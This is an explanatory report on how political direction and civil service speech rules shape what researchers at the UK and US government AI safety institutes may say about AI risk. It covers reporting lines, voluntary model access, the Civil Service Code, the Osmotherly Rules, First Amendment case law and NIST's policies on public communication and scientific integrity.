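# Political Neutrality and Political Direction at the UK and US Government AI Safety Institutes

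## The two institutes and the officials who work in them

The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the United States are government offices that test advanced AI models and advise on the dangers they find. Both date from November 2023, when each country named its office the AI Safety Institute. Their staff are public officials who answer to ministers or to a president. An election can replace those superiors, and rules on political activity and public comment limit what the officials may say. A statement about AI risk from either office could therefore be an expert's opinion, a government's position, or an expert's opinion changed to fit a government's position.

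The British institute's abbreviation, UK AISI, stayed the same when "Safety" in its name became "Security" in February 2025. The American institute was US AISI at first, became CAISI in June 2025 and has been CAISSI since autumn 2026. "The US institute" refers to it under all three names. A person's "risk view" is their judgement of which harms from AI are likely, how bad they would be and what anyone should do about them.

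### Why both governments began testing AI

In 2023 the people who knew most about what the newest models could do worked for the companies that sold them. Governments had to rely on what those companies told them or build their own expertise.

The British institute grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with large consequences for jobs and national security. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled. He announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

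The American institute dates from the same weeks. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023, and the Commerce Department set up US AISI inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST already kept the country's official time and wrote its encryption standards, so measuring AI was a natural extension. In 2024 it also launched an AI safety consortium with about 200 industry partners. Biden's order soon became a partisan issue. The National quotes the 2024 Republican platform, which promised to repeal a "dangerous executive order that hinders AI innovation". In Britain, the Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute it inherited from the Conservatives.

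### Model evaluation and voluntary access

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. To measure capability, testers pick a harm, say a cyber-attack, and break it into tasks that a computer or an expert can score, such as finding a flaw in a program or getting into a simulated network. They run the model on each task many times, usually with tools an attacker would have, and compare its success rate with that of earlier models or skilled people. To test safeguards, a "red team" tries to trick the model into helping with something it should refuse.

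In one example of its work, described on its home page, the AI Security Institute compared the cyber skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of the leading closed models. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months.

A finding like this is a measurement, and people of very different politics could accept it. To conclude that a four-month gap is dangerous, someone also has to judge how many people would misuse an open model, how good the defences are and what would be lost by restricting it. Before any of this, someone had to decide that cyber-attacks deserved testing. Political pressure can more easily influence the choice of what to test and the judgement of danger than the scoring.

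Testers need access to a model, ideally before its public release, but no law guarantees it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and that changing this would take legislation. The institute therefore relies on companies' goodwill. Its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, which gives companies a reason to cooperate, but they may stop for reasons outside the institute's control. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a September 2026 Politico report that the White House had asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic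 had withheld its latest model from the institute.

American testing is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) that leading companies voluntarily agreed under Biden to share details of their models with the new office. In September 2026, President Donald Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

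An institute that will soon need a company's cooperation has a motive to word its findings gently, whoever is in government. Mild language from either institute could therefore reflect that motive rather than political influence, although the motive alone doesn't prove that anyone acted on it.

### Who gives the orders in Britain

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) work in teams. Its job listings show teams for cyber and autonomous systems, chemical and biological risks, "human influence", and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, oversee the teams.

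The reporting line above UK AISI's directors changed in July 2026. Until then, the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), under that department's secretary of state. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that month, abolished DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moves the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and creates an AI Taskforce alongside it to run overall strategy.

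It is less clear which minister is in charge from day to day. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends Cabinet without being a full member and also has a role in the business department. Ball (2026) reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that a new unit at Number 10 would take charge of UK AISI, but could not tell how much of AI policy Narayan would oversee. The page of the institute's website where de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) posted their late-November letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, still names DSIT as the parent department. Formally, the institute's researchers are now closer to the prime minister than at any time since Sunak left office.

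Most British civil servants are career officials, meaning that a department hired them on merit, after open competition, and expects them to stay when the government changes. UK AISI hired many of its technical staff without open competition. The law lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this hiring, waive that requirement where the needs of the service justify it. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission therefore gave UK AISI "class approvals", which let it fill certain kinds of post without asking each time, as long as candidates pass several technical and behavioural interviews.

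These appointments are for a fixed period. The Civil Service Commission (2024) reminded departments that they can approve exceptions themselves for up to two years below the most senior grades. The Commission publishes the names of people appointed at the most senior grades, and Civil Service Commission (2025) lists Vicky Langstone as the institute's head of testing on a 24-month temporary appointment. DSIT said in its *Response* to a request for figures that many of its recent appointments by exception were technical staff for the institute.

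A fixed-term specialist is a civil servant while the contract lasts, but has different incentives from a permanent official. A specialist with 18 months left and a standing offer from an AI company can risk annoying a minister, while one who hopes for a renewal may prefer not to.

UK AISI also has a chair from outside the career civil service; the first was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Jade Leung does not fit the usual categories, because she was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI at the same time, first for Keir Starmer and then for Burnham. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would leave both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, along with a part-time fellowship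 at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

### Who gives the orders in the United States

In the US, researchers formally report to the institute's director, who reports to the director of NIST, and above them are the secretary of commerce and the president. Political appointments reach further down this chain than in Britain. A political appointee is an official whom the government of the day picks and who normally leaves with it. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, is one, and the president also chooses NIST's director, subject to the Senate's consent. The researchers are ordinarily NIST employees hired for their technical skill.

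*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Chris Fall resigned as the US institute's director in July 2026 after three months in the job. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then, so one person now occupies two levels of the hierarchy.

The institute now has a second line of command, which runs to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the institute. The site also reported that three senior institute officials would now move to the White House and report to the two men. In November two former officials told the Associated Press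 anonymously that staff had been instructed to report informally to the White House. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they come from different newsrooms and both describe institute staff reporting to the White House.

Critics told the Associated Press that findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought being near the president might bring the institute prominence and money.

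The US institute gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That implies roughly $80 million, or £60 million, a year for UK AISI. The British government promised UK AISI another £120 million, about two years' spending at the present rate, in its October 2026 budget package, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The Associated Press describes the size of the US institute only as "tiny", and the departure of three senior people is a serious loss for an office that small.

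### Four ways to express a risk view

An official's view of AI risk can appear in a published finding, an institutional statement, personal speech or private advice. Different restraints apply to each, so it helps to know which of these a given sentence comes from.

The institutes' published findings are their evaluation reports and papers. These contain data that outsiders can dispute, so it is hard to distort them unnoticed. Withholding findings is easier, and the US institute has stopped making its research public.

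An institutional statement gives the organisation's position in its own name or its minister's. Such statements often repeat researchers' wording. In the spring of 2026 UK AISI tested Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, and judged it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, then repeated that judgement as a government warning in *AI cyber threats* (2026), an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April. The law firm Wiggin quotes the phrase in *Government publishes open letter to businesses*.

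Personal speech covers interviews, articles and posts. Officials can speak in an official capacity, as part of the job, or in a personal capacity, as private citizens, and it is often hard to tell which they are doing. While she held both her positions, Leung told a reporter that what keeps her up at night is how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond. She was speaking as an official, though the remark sounds like a private worry, and it would not have embarrassed any minister. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in public that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI posing a species-ending risk within ten years, and MPs soon questioned Burnham about it in the Commons. If one of Burnham's own officials had given that number, the obvious next question would have been whether the government agreed.

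Private advice is what officials tell ministers in briefings, memos and conversation. It can be the frankest channel and is the hardest to study, because the recipient normally decides whether anyone else sees it. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and Number 10 published the letter online the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). That same day, Burnham cited an institute finding that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems helping to improve AI systems, had sped up sharply in recent months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can control it* (2026). The advice supported what the prime minister wanted to say. Advice that contradicted him might have remained unpublished, so published letters are a poor sample of those officials write.

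Parliament has a weaker claim on this channel than ministers do. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that his committee of MPs had asked in July to meet the institute, waited until September for an answer, and then been offered a date when Parliament was not sitting.

### Three effects of pressure

A government that puts pressure on one of these institutes might change what staff believe, by persuading them or by replacing them with people who think differently. It might limit what they say without changing their beliefs, through an order or through self-censorship, which is holding back a view without being told to, for fear of the consequences. Or it might change what they study, by moving people and money from one harm to another. A researcher reassigned from bias to bioweapons may hold the same beliefs as before and be free to state them, but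 have no new work on bias to publish.

The published wording can look the same whether researchers changed their views, their language or their work. When Kyle (2025, *AI Security Institute*) renamed UK AISI as its minister, he told Parliament that the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". If a report from before the renaming listed biased outputs among a model's risks and a later one left them out, the researchers might have come to think bias a minor risk, might have thought it as serious as ever but dropped the word to avoid trouble, or might not have tested for it that year. Kyle himself said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", which would mean that only the name had changed. The two reports would be consistent with any of these explanations, and choosing between them would require the internal drafts, the work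 plans and budgets, or an account from someone who was there.

### Timeline

- **November 2023:** Britain and the United States each announce an AI Safety Institute.
- **July 2024:** Labour wins the British general election; Keir Starmer replaces Rishi Sunak.
- **January 2025:** Donald Trump returns to office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI.
- **February 2025:** UK AISI becomes the AI Security Institute.
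- **June 2025:** US AISI becomes CAISI.
- **April 2026:** CAISI's new director loses the post within days; Chris Fall takes over.
- **July 2026:** Fall resigns; Andy Burnham becomes prime minister and moves UK AISI to the Cabinet Office.
- **September 2026:** Politico reports a White House request that AI companies withhold new models from UK AISI.
- **Autumn 2026:** CAISI becomes CAISSI.
- **30 November 2026:** Number 10 publishes the UK AISI directors' letter to Burnham.

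## What British civil servants may say

UK AISI's fixed-term specialists have the same duties as career Treasury officials. None of the main rules on what civil servants may say mentions AI, and most date from 2010 to 2016. Under these rules, officials are fairly free to tell ministers what they think but have very little freedom to tell anyone else.

### The 2010 Act and the Civil Service Code

The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires the Minister for the Civil Service, in practice the prime minister, to publish a code of conduct. At a minimum, the code must require civil servants to assist the government "whatever its political complexion", and to do so with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Only Parliament can change this minimum, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Ministers can rewrite the rest by laying a new version before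 Parliament, which doesn't have to vote on it. In 2015 they used this power to require civil servants to get a minister's authorisation before any contact with the media.

*The Civil Service code* (2015) defines four values. Integrity means putting public duty before personal interests, and honesty means being "truthful and open". Objectivity means basing advice and decisions on rigorous analysis of the evidence. Impartiality means judging each case on its merits and serving governments of any party equally well.

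In a private briefing, objectivity and impartiality usually require the same conduct, because an official who gives the same evidence to a Labour minister and a Conservative one satisfies both. In public, the two can conflict. Suppose tests convince a researcher that AI models will soon do most AI research unaided, while one party is campaigning for a legal limit on such systems and another against it. A researcher who announced this conclusion would report the evidence faithfully but also give one side a campaign quotation. The Code requires officials to keep the confidence of current ministers while making sure they could win the same confidence from a future government, and even a true, well-supported statement can breach that requirement.

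The duty to keep ministers' confidence may also give officials some reason to soften bad news in private. But the Code forbids them to "ignore inconvenient facts" when giving advice, or to deceive or knowingly mislead ministers or Parliament. These duties leave ministers with much more power to keep officials silent than to dictate what they say. A minister may decide that nobody from UK AISI will discuss a test result on the radio, but if the minister told a researcher to describe a dangerous model as safe, the researcher would have grounds to refuse. Selective emphasis is harder to challenge, because a summary that opens with a model's two good results and leaves the bad one to an appendix contains nothing false.

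The authorisation rule has a constitutional background. Dame Antonia Romeo, who heads the civil service as cabinet secretary, said in a November lecture that civil servants have "no separate legal personality from the Minister". This comes from a 1943 court case, and Romeo (2026), in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, called it the core principle under which the service still operates. The principle concerns decisions rather than opinions, but it helps explain why a listener might take an official's remark for the government's view.

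The Code's wording may soon change, as updating it is one of Romeo's objectives for 2026–27 (Markson, 2026, *Cabinet secretary objectives published for first time in a decade*). When an MP asked for a timetable, Thomas-Symonds, a Cabinet Office minister, gave none (Thomas-Symonds, 2026, *Civil Servants*). Romeo said in her lecture that protecting the values in the Code is essential, so the rules on media contact or public comment seem more likely to change than the four values.

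### Political activity and outside publication

The *Civil Service management code* (2013) contains more detailed rules, which departments must write into their staff's terms of employment. The rules on conduct date from a November 2016 revision.

Its definition of national political activity goes beyond working for a party to include speaking in public on "matters of national political controversy" and expressing views on them in letters to the press, books, articles or leaflets. Members of the Senior Civil Service, people at the levels immediately below and trainees on the Fast Stream graduate scheme may not do any of this. Staff in industrial and non-office grades are free to do all of it, and everyone else must ask permission unless their department has already given it to their whole grade or area. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Parliament Election* guidance used the same three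 groups for the May 2026 vote.

UK AISI researchers have office jobs, so their seniority determines whether they may ask for permission to take part in political activity or are barred from it. Departments should normally grant permission unless the post is "sensitive", meaning that it involves advising ministers closely, touches on national security, or requires the holder to speak for the government to companies or foreign states. Much of UK AISI's work fits at least one of these descriptions. Departments must explain any refusal and tell the person how to appeal. They can withdraw permission without notice.

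Even with permission, officials outside the industrial and non-office grades must express political views with moderation and avoid comment "altogether" on controversies affecting their own ministers' responsibilities. For UK AISI's staff, those were the science secretary's responsibilities until the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. They are now the prime minister's, which cover the whole of government. Read literally, the rule now covers far more subjects than it did in June, although no minister seems to have intended this when moving the institute.

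For most researchers, the rules on publication matter more than those on politics. Officials must get approval before making any public statement that might disclose official information or that draws on experience from their job. The Management Code applies this to publications, broadcasts and "other public discussion". An AI researcher's opinions on AI nearly always draw on experience from the job, so a UK AISI evaluator could probably say little about AI risk, beyond repeating published material, without first asking for approval. Officials who publish Crown copyright material in learned journals or conference proceedings don't need the separate approval that a commercial book deal would require, but they still have to clear the contents.

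The same code bars civil servants from answering surveys or taking part in research on attitudes to political or policy matters in their official capacity, even anonymously. A researcher therefore could not find out what UK AISI staff think about regulating AI by sending the institute a questionnaire. Staff could answer privately, but the other restrictions would still apply, and those willing to take the risk might not be typical of their colleagues.

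Civil servants who share a worry about AI can't easily use an official staff network to campaign. Ministers tightened the rules on these networks in September 2025, after what they called inappropriate events. According to the government's announcement, *Civil Service staff networks to only meet outside working hours*, a senior civil servant must now approve every event and the networks must remain impartial.

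### Public events and social media

In June 2025, Number 10's communications team privately instructed officials not to speak at events that included questions from the audience or where organisers expected journalists. Markson (2025) reported the objections that followed in *New rules on officials speaking in public will have 'chilling effect'*. Two of the critics, Hannah White and Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, accepted in *The government should not ban public servants from speaking in public* that ministers should be the main spokespeople but objected to making them the only ones. They argued that officials often know the technical detail better and learn about other people's views by answering questions. They also pointed out that most of the remarks by officials that had caused trouble came from private staff meetings, which the ban would not have covered.

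Other critics included Alastair Campbell, Tony Blair's former communications director, and Sir John Kingman, a former senior Treasury official. Civil Service World's *Former top civil servants sign letter urging ministers to withdraw guidance* reported that they signed a letter to The Times calling the guidance a "mistake". When an MP asked ministers to publish the guidance, Gould (2025), in *Civil Servants*, cited the existing duty to clear material in advance, implying that the rules had not changed. But that duty lets a department approve a talk with questions afterwards, and the June instruction ruled such talks out.

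The government relaxed its position in stages. Sir Chris Wormald, then cabinet secretary, confirmed in correspondence with White that "scientific and medical experts" could continue to appear publicly and in the media. In October 2025, ministers added that officials could take part in events for people in their own field, though they might need further approval if journalists were likely to attend. *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public* (Markson, 2025) quotes the think tank calling this "an encouraging return to common sense".

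UK AISI's researchers have a good claim to count as scientific experts. If they do, the exemption would let them present a paper at a machine-learning conference and take questions about its methods. But the exemption rests on guidance that the government hasn't published, so outsiders can't check how it defines an expert. Burnham's government could also tighten the exemption again without asking Parliament.

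Officials must meet the Code's standards online as they must elsewhere, whether they post officially or personally, so a profile line such as "views my own" doesn't exempt a post from them. A person in doubt should not post. In the foreword to *Social media guidance for civil servants* (2014), Francis Maude, the minister responsible at the time, encouraged civil servants to use social media to explain their work and draw on new ideas, but warned that they would face more scrutiny there. Regan summarised the document for members of a staff federation in *Social Media Guidance for Civil Servants*.

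### Evidence to Parliament

Committees of MPs can question officials directly, but the government's guidance for witnesses leaves officials little room to speak independently of ministers. The Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), usually called the Osmotherly Rules, treats officials as their ministers' representatives, who give evidence under ministers' directions and "not in a personal capacity". Officials should be as helpful as they can in providing information and withhold nothing that the department would have to release under freedom of information law. But they should keep to facts and explanation, and avoid discussing the merits of alternative policies or the advice they gave.

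If an MP asked a UK AISI witness how often a model had broken into a simulated network, the witness could answer, security permitting. If the MP then asked whether Britain should ban such models, the witness would have to refer the question to the minister.

Ministers also choose which officials appear before a committee. A committee may ask for a named official, and the presumption is that the minister will agree, but the minister can send someone else. As a last resort, the committee can ask the House of Commons to enforce an order for the official to attend. Even then, the Cabinet Office considers the official subject to the minister's instructions.

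Parliament has never accepted these rules as its own. Vize, writing in Civil Service World, points out that they are only a government document, so they can't limit what a committee may ask. Parliamentary privilege also bars a department from disciplining anyone for giving evidence, which the House might treat as contempt. A researcher who gave a personal opinion under questioning would break the guidance, but the department would be unwise to punish them, though it could send a different witness next time.

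### Elections

In the weeks before an election, officials must take extra care not to affect the campaign. The *May 2026 elections guidance on conduct for civil servants* allowed normal government business to continue but called for particular care over announcements that could influence the vote. It repeated that officials must not use public resources for party purposes or do anything that could call their political impartiality into question.

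Restrictions are tighter before a general election, when the government may change. By convention, ministers then put off major new decisions and departments say less in public. If UK AISI finished an alarming evaluation three weeks before polling day, and the parties disagreed about AI regulation, its managers would have to decide whether publishing the result or withholding it would look more political. Waiting is usually safer for the institute, although voters might have wanted to know the result before voting.

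### Raising a concern and blowing the whistle

An official who believes someone has asked them to break the Code should first tell a line manager or a "nominated officer", whom the department has appointed to advise on the Code. If the response isn't reasonable, the official has a right under the Act to complain to the Civil Service Commission, which will also consider taking a complaint directly. The department must make sure nobody suffers for raising a concern. The Civil Service Commission's *Updated Civil Service Code Complaints Guidance* (2025) covers who may complain, what they may complain about, and how an investigation can end.

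This route works best for improper instructions. A researcher would have a strong complaint if a manager told them to delete a test result from a briefing so that a minister wouldn't see it. They would have no grounds for complaint if they only thought the government's AI policy was reckless, because a reckless policy doesn't breach the Code. The Commission can investigate and make recommendations, but it can't order a department to put things right. If the matter remains unresolved and the official still feels unable to carry out an instruction, *The Civil Service code* leaves resignation as the only option.

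Whistleblowing law offers separate and narrower protection. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers from dismissal or other retaliation if they reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and shows certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including crimes, breaches of legal obligations and threats to health or safety. Workers qualify fairly easily if they tell their employer, but must meet further conditions if they tell a newspaper. The Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, and the Official Secrets Acts may cover some results of the UK institute's tests of whether models can help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

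A researcher who revealed a company's cover-up of an illegal release of hazardous material could plausibly claim protection under whistleblowing law. One who told a journalist that ministers weren't worried enough about superintelligence probably couldn't, since that is an opinion about policy. Disclosing a secret test result that shows a real danger to the public is the hardest case. The danger could bring the disclosure within the law, but the researcher would lose that protection if making the disclosure were a crime.

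### Which rules have legal force

| Rule | Where its force comes from | What can happen after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Official Secrets Acts | Criminal law | Prosecution |
| Civil Service Code | The 2010 Act requires it; the employment contract includes it | Discipline, up to dismissal |
| Management Code | Government instructions to departments, which put them into staff terms | Discipline, up to dismissal |
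| Social media and public-speaking guidance | Government guidance on applying the two codes | Discipline, if the conduct also breaches a code |
| Osmotherly Rules | Government guidance and custom; Parliament has not endorsed them | No discipline for giving evidence |
| Pre-election rules | Custom, backed by the Code's duty of impartiality | Discipline, if the conduct also breaches the Code |

UK AISI does not appear to publish its own policy on staff speech, though it may well have an internal one. The Management Code lets ministers authorise media contact in advance for whole groups of posts or areas of work, so UK AISI's researchers might have standing permission to discuss their published papers with journalists, or they might need approval for every interview. The public rules don't establish which applies, though it would make a large difference to how freely researchers speak.

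### One researcher's view on superintelligence

A UK AISI researcher some way below the senior grades might think governments should prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) until someone shows that it is safe, a policy no British government has adopted. The researcher might consider signing an open letter in favour of the policy, posting the view online and putting it in advice to a minister.

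The rules clearly bar the researcher from signing the letter as a member of UK AISI without approval, or from supporting it with unpublished test results. If the researcher signs with only a name, a manager has to decide whether a ban on superintelligence is a matter of national political controversy, a phrase the Management Code doesn't define. The researcher could argue that the letter is a scientific warning and that people of every party have signed it. But signing it means calling for a law in a field where the researcher's own ministers make policy, and it is hard to argue that the duty to avoid comment on such controversies doesn't apply. A careful manager would probably refuse. For someone in a senior grade or just below, the only question would be whether the letter was political, because nobody could give that person permission to sign if it was.

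A researcher who signed such a letter before joining UK AISI would not be in breach, since the duties begin with the job. Most of the institute's staff who appear on the letter would therefore have signed it before they were hired, and the absence of a staff member's name would be almost no evidence of what they believed.

The researcher may share a paper that UK AISI has published and repeat its findings, but may not post confidential results or personally attack a minister. Posting "Governments should ban superintelligence until it is safe" would need the same permission as the letter, even outside working hours and from a private account. A manager would have to judge a vaguer post, such as "I find the pace of progress worrying". It recommends no policy, but it comes from someone whose job is to measure that progress, and a newspaper could turn it into a story about a government expert's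 fears. If a reporter then asked for more, the researcher would need a minister's authorisation to reply.

In advice to the minister, however, the researcher may argue for prohibition. If the evidence supports that argument, objectivity requires the researcher to include it even when the minister would rather not read it. The advice must also fairly present the other options, the costs of a ban and the evidence against it, because officials may not let personal political views determine what they advise. If the minister then decides against a ban, as the minister is free to do, the researcher must not obstruct the decision, leak the advice or reveal it to a committee of MPs without authority.

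A researcher who can't accept this can only resign. A former official can sign the letter the next day, though the duty to keep official information confidential never ends. If the researcher joins a campaign group that lobbies for a ban, the government's rules on outside jobs can also stop them from lobbying ministers on its behalf for up to two years.

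## What US federal employees may say

A US official may sign an open letter calling on governments to prohibit superintelligence. The official might have to show the letter to a manager first, but the manager couldn't stop them from signing just because the White House disagrees. The First Amendment to the US Constitution gives officials this freedom because it limits the government even as an employer. It mainly protects what they say as private citizens. Staff at the US institute rely on Commerce Department and NIST rules to protect what they write at work.

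### The constitutional test

Most of the test comes from three Supreme Court decisions. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), an Illinois school board dismissed a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for writing to a local newspaper about how the board divided money between teaching and sport. Some of Pickering's claims were wrong, but the Court ruled in his favour because nobody had shown that he made them knowingly or recklessly. It told judges to weigh an employee's interest in commenting as a citizen on public matters against the government's interest in running its services efficiently.

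*United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), or NTEU, concerned a law that banned federal employees from taking payment for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their jobs. Its challengers included a postal worker who lectured on the Quaker religion and a government microbiologist who reviewed dance. The Court held that the government needs a stronger justification for a rule that restricts so many people's speech in advance than for punishing one person for one remark. The government must show that the harms it fears are real, and the Court found that it had not done so.

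Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote a memo warning his superiors that a sworn statement used to get a search warrant was seriously inaccurate. He said they retaliated against him. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the First Amendment didn't protect the memo, because writing it was part of his job.

A judge who applies these cases to a federal employee works through roughly these steps:

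1. Did the employee speak as part of the job? If so, the First Amendment claim fails.
2. If not, did the speech concern a public matter, as opposed to a private workplace grievance?
3. If it did, does the government's interest in an efficient workplace outweigh the employee's interest in speaking?
4. If the employee is challenging a general rule, has the government shown that the rule prevents real harm to its work?

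AI risk easily counts as a public matter, so most disputes about it would concern the first and third steps. An AI evaluator can still speak about AI as a citizen. In *Lane v. Franks* (2014), the Court explained that the test is whether the speech itself is ordinarily part of the employee's duties, not whether it merely concerns them. The Court applied the same framework in 2022 to a football coach's prayers on the field after games.

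Under *Garcetti*, the First Amendment does not protect what evaluators at the US institute write in test reports and internal warnings, although this is the writing the government most needs to be candid. Any protection has to come from statutes or the department's own rules.

### Elections and job titles

The Hatch Act of 1939 restricts federal employees' activity aimed at the success or failure of a party, a partisan group or a candidate in a partisan election. Most NIST researchers may campaign in their own time, but not on duty or in a government building, and they may never solicit political donations from the public. Career members of the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of managers, may not take an active part in running a campaign even off duty.

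The Hatch Act doesn't cover policy opinions that aren't tied to a party or candidate. An employee may therefore say "Congress should ban superintelligence", but may not post "Vote for the senator who would ban it" from an office computer. The Office of Special Counsel investigates breaches, and employees can lose their jobs over them. In April 2025 it relaxed its reading of the Act so that employees may again display a candidate's name or slogan at work once the election is over.

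Federal ethics rules bar officials from using their titles to suggest that the government endorses a private opinion. A researcher who writes for a newspaper may list the NIST job among several biographical details, as long as it is no more prominent than the others. In a scientific journal, the researcher may use the title with a clear disclaimer. The rules also bar officials from using non-public information for private benefit, and usually from accepting payment for writing about their current assignments.

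### The Commerce Department's rules on public communication

The Department of Commerce's main order on speech, DAO 219-1, *Public Communications* (2008), is older than the US institute and has remained in place through several changes of government. It was still in the department's *Department Administrative Orders* list in December 2025, and the department's *Updates* page, which runs to October 2026, shows no later change to it.

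The order classifies public communication by subject and by whether the employee prepared it as official work. Work is official if a superior asked for it or if it took substantial working time, government resources or help from colleagues on duty.

| Kind of communication | Who reviews it first | What the reviewer may consider |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research, such as a scientific paper | The head of NIST or a delegate | Anything except the implications for policy, budget or management |
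| Official communication with the media | The head of NIST or a delegate, and a public affairs office | No fixed limit, but public affairs staff may not alter the science |
| Other official communication, such as a speech to industry | The head of NIST or a delegate, and public affairs if the subject is controversial | The same |
| Personal communication about the department's work in the employee's field | The head of NIST or a delegate, within 14 days | Restricted material, ethics rules and whether readers might mistake it for an official view |
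| Personal communication unrelated to the department | Nobody | Nothing |

Employees have the most freedom to speak about fundamental research. Once NIST has approved any written material, researchers may discuss their findings with journalists without a press officer. They may also draw their own conclusions, with a disclaimer if someone might mistake these for the department's. Work does not count as fundamental research if it includes proprietary or classified information or extends into policy.

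This exclusion matters a great deal at an institute that tests unreleased models. A paper comparing open-weight models could qualify as fundamental research, but a report on a company's unreleased model, based on details supplied in confidence, probably couldn't, even if the scientific methods were identical. The report would instead be an official communication, and the ban on refusing approval because of policy implications would not apply.

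An employee's immediate supervisor decides which category a communication belongs to. An employee who disagrees can appeal in writing within 45 days and should get an answer within two business days. If NIST refuses to approve a research paper, the appeal goes to the senior career employee there, but disputes about classification can go up to the deputy secretary of commerce, a political appointee. A manager who wanted to block a paper would therefore be more likely to succeed by classifying it as policy than by rejecting it as research.

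The order requires employees to give notice of personal writing and submit it for review in advance, but gives the reviewer no power to reject an opinion. Even so, *NTEU* made this sort of general restriction harder to defend. The short deadline and narrow grounds for review would help the department in court.

### NIST's scientific integrity policy

The latest public version of NIST's order, *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024), prohibits political interference at every stage of research, from design to reporting. It counts interference as political if it comes from political officials or has partisan or ideological motives. The order applies to political appointees as well as scientists, and managers may not pressure scientists to change their data or professional opinions.

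The order also recognises that political appointees may set research priorities but may not use that power to suppress findings. For example, a new director could move the US institute from studying bias to studying cyber-attacks, but stopping publication of a finished bias study because the result was embarrassing would be suppression. Some cases are harder to classify, such as when a director cancels a study after hearing its likely result.

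Scientists may give opinions in a personal capacity and may name NIST in a social media profile if it is clear that they aren't speaking for it. In official communications, they need approval before making statements that someone could interpret as a judgement of government policy. Other agencies have similar clauses. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government whistleblowers, considers these clauses unconstitutional and argued that the restriction "serves no discernible public purpose". PEER's *Gag Provisions Embedded in Federal Scientific Integrity Policies* (2024) quotes one from the Department of Agriculture.

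The constitutional argument against NIST's clause looks weak after *Garcetti*, because the clause applies only to official communications. PEER's practical objection is stronger. A scientist who finds that a safeguard fails can report the failure rate, but needs permission to add that a policy relying on the safeguard is unwise.

It is unclear how much of the 2024 order still has force. An executive order of May 2025 temporarily restored the integrity policies in force on 19 January 2021. For NIST, that appears to mean *Scientific Integrity* (2019). The executive order also required agencies to re-examine everything issued under Biden. In August 2025, NIST still described its policy on its website as keeping research free from political allegiances "that are not essential to the practice of science".

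### "Gold Standard Science"

The May 2025 order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), lists nine qualities that government science should have, including reproducibility, openness about uncertainty and unbiased peer review. Few scientists would object to any of the nine. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential findings, and their integrity policies should protect people who hold dissenting scientific opinions.

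The dispute is mainly about who enforces these standards. Each agency head must put a "senior appointee", normally a presidential appointee or a non-career senior executive, in charge of handling alleged violations. This person can correct scientific information and refer employees for discipline. The order makes this process the only way to handle such allegations unless the law requires another. The appointee may consult scientists when setting up the process but doesn't have to.

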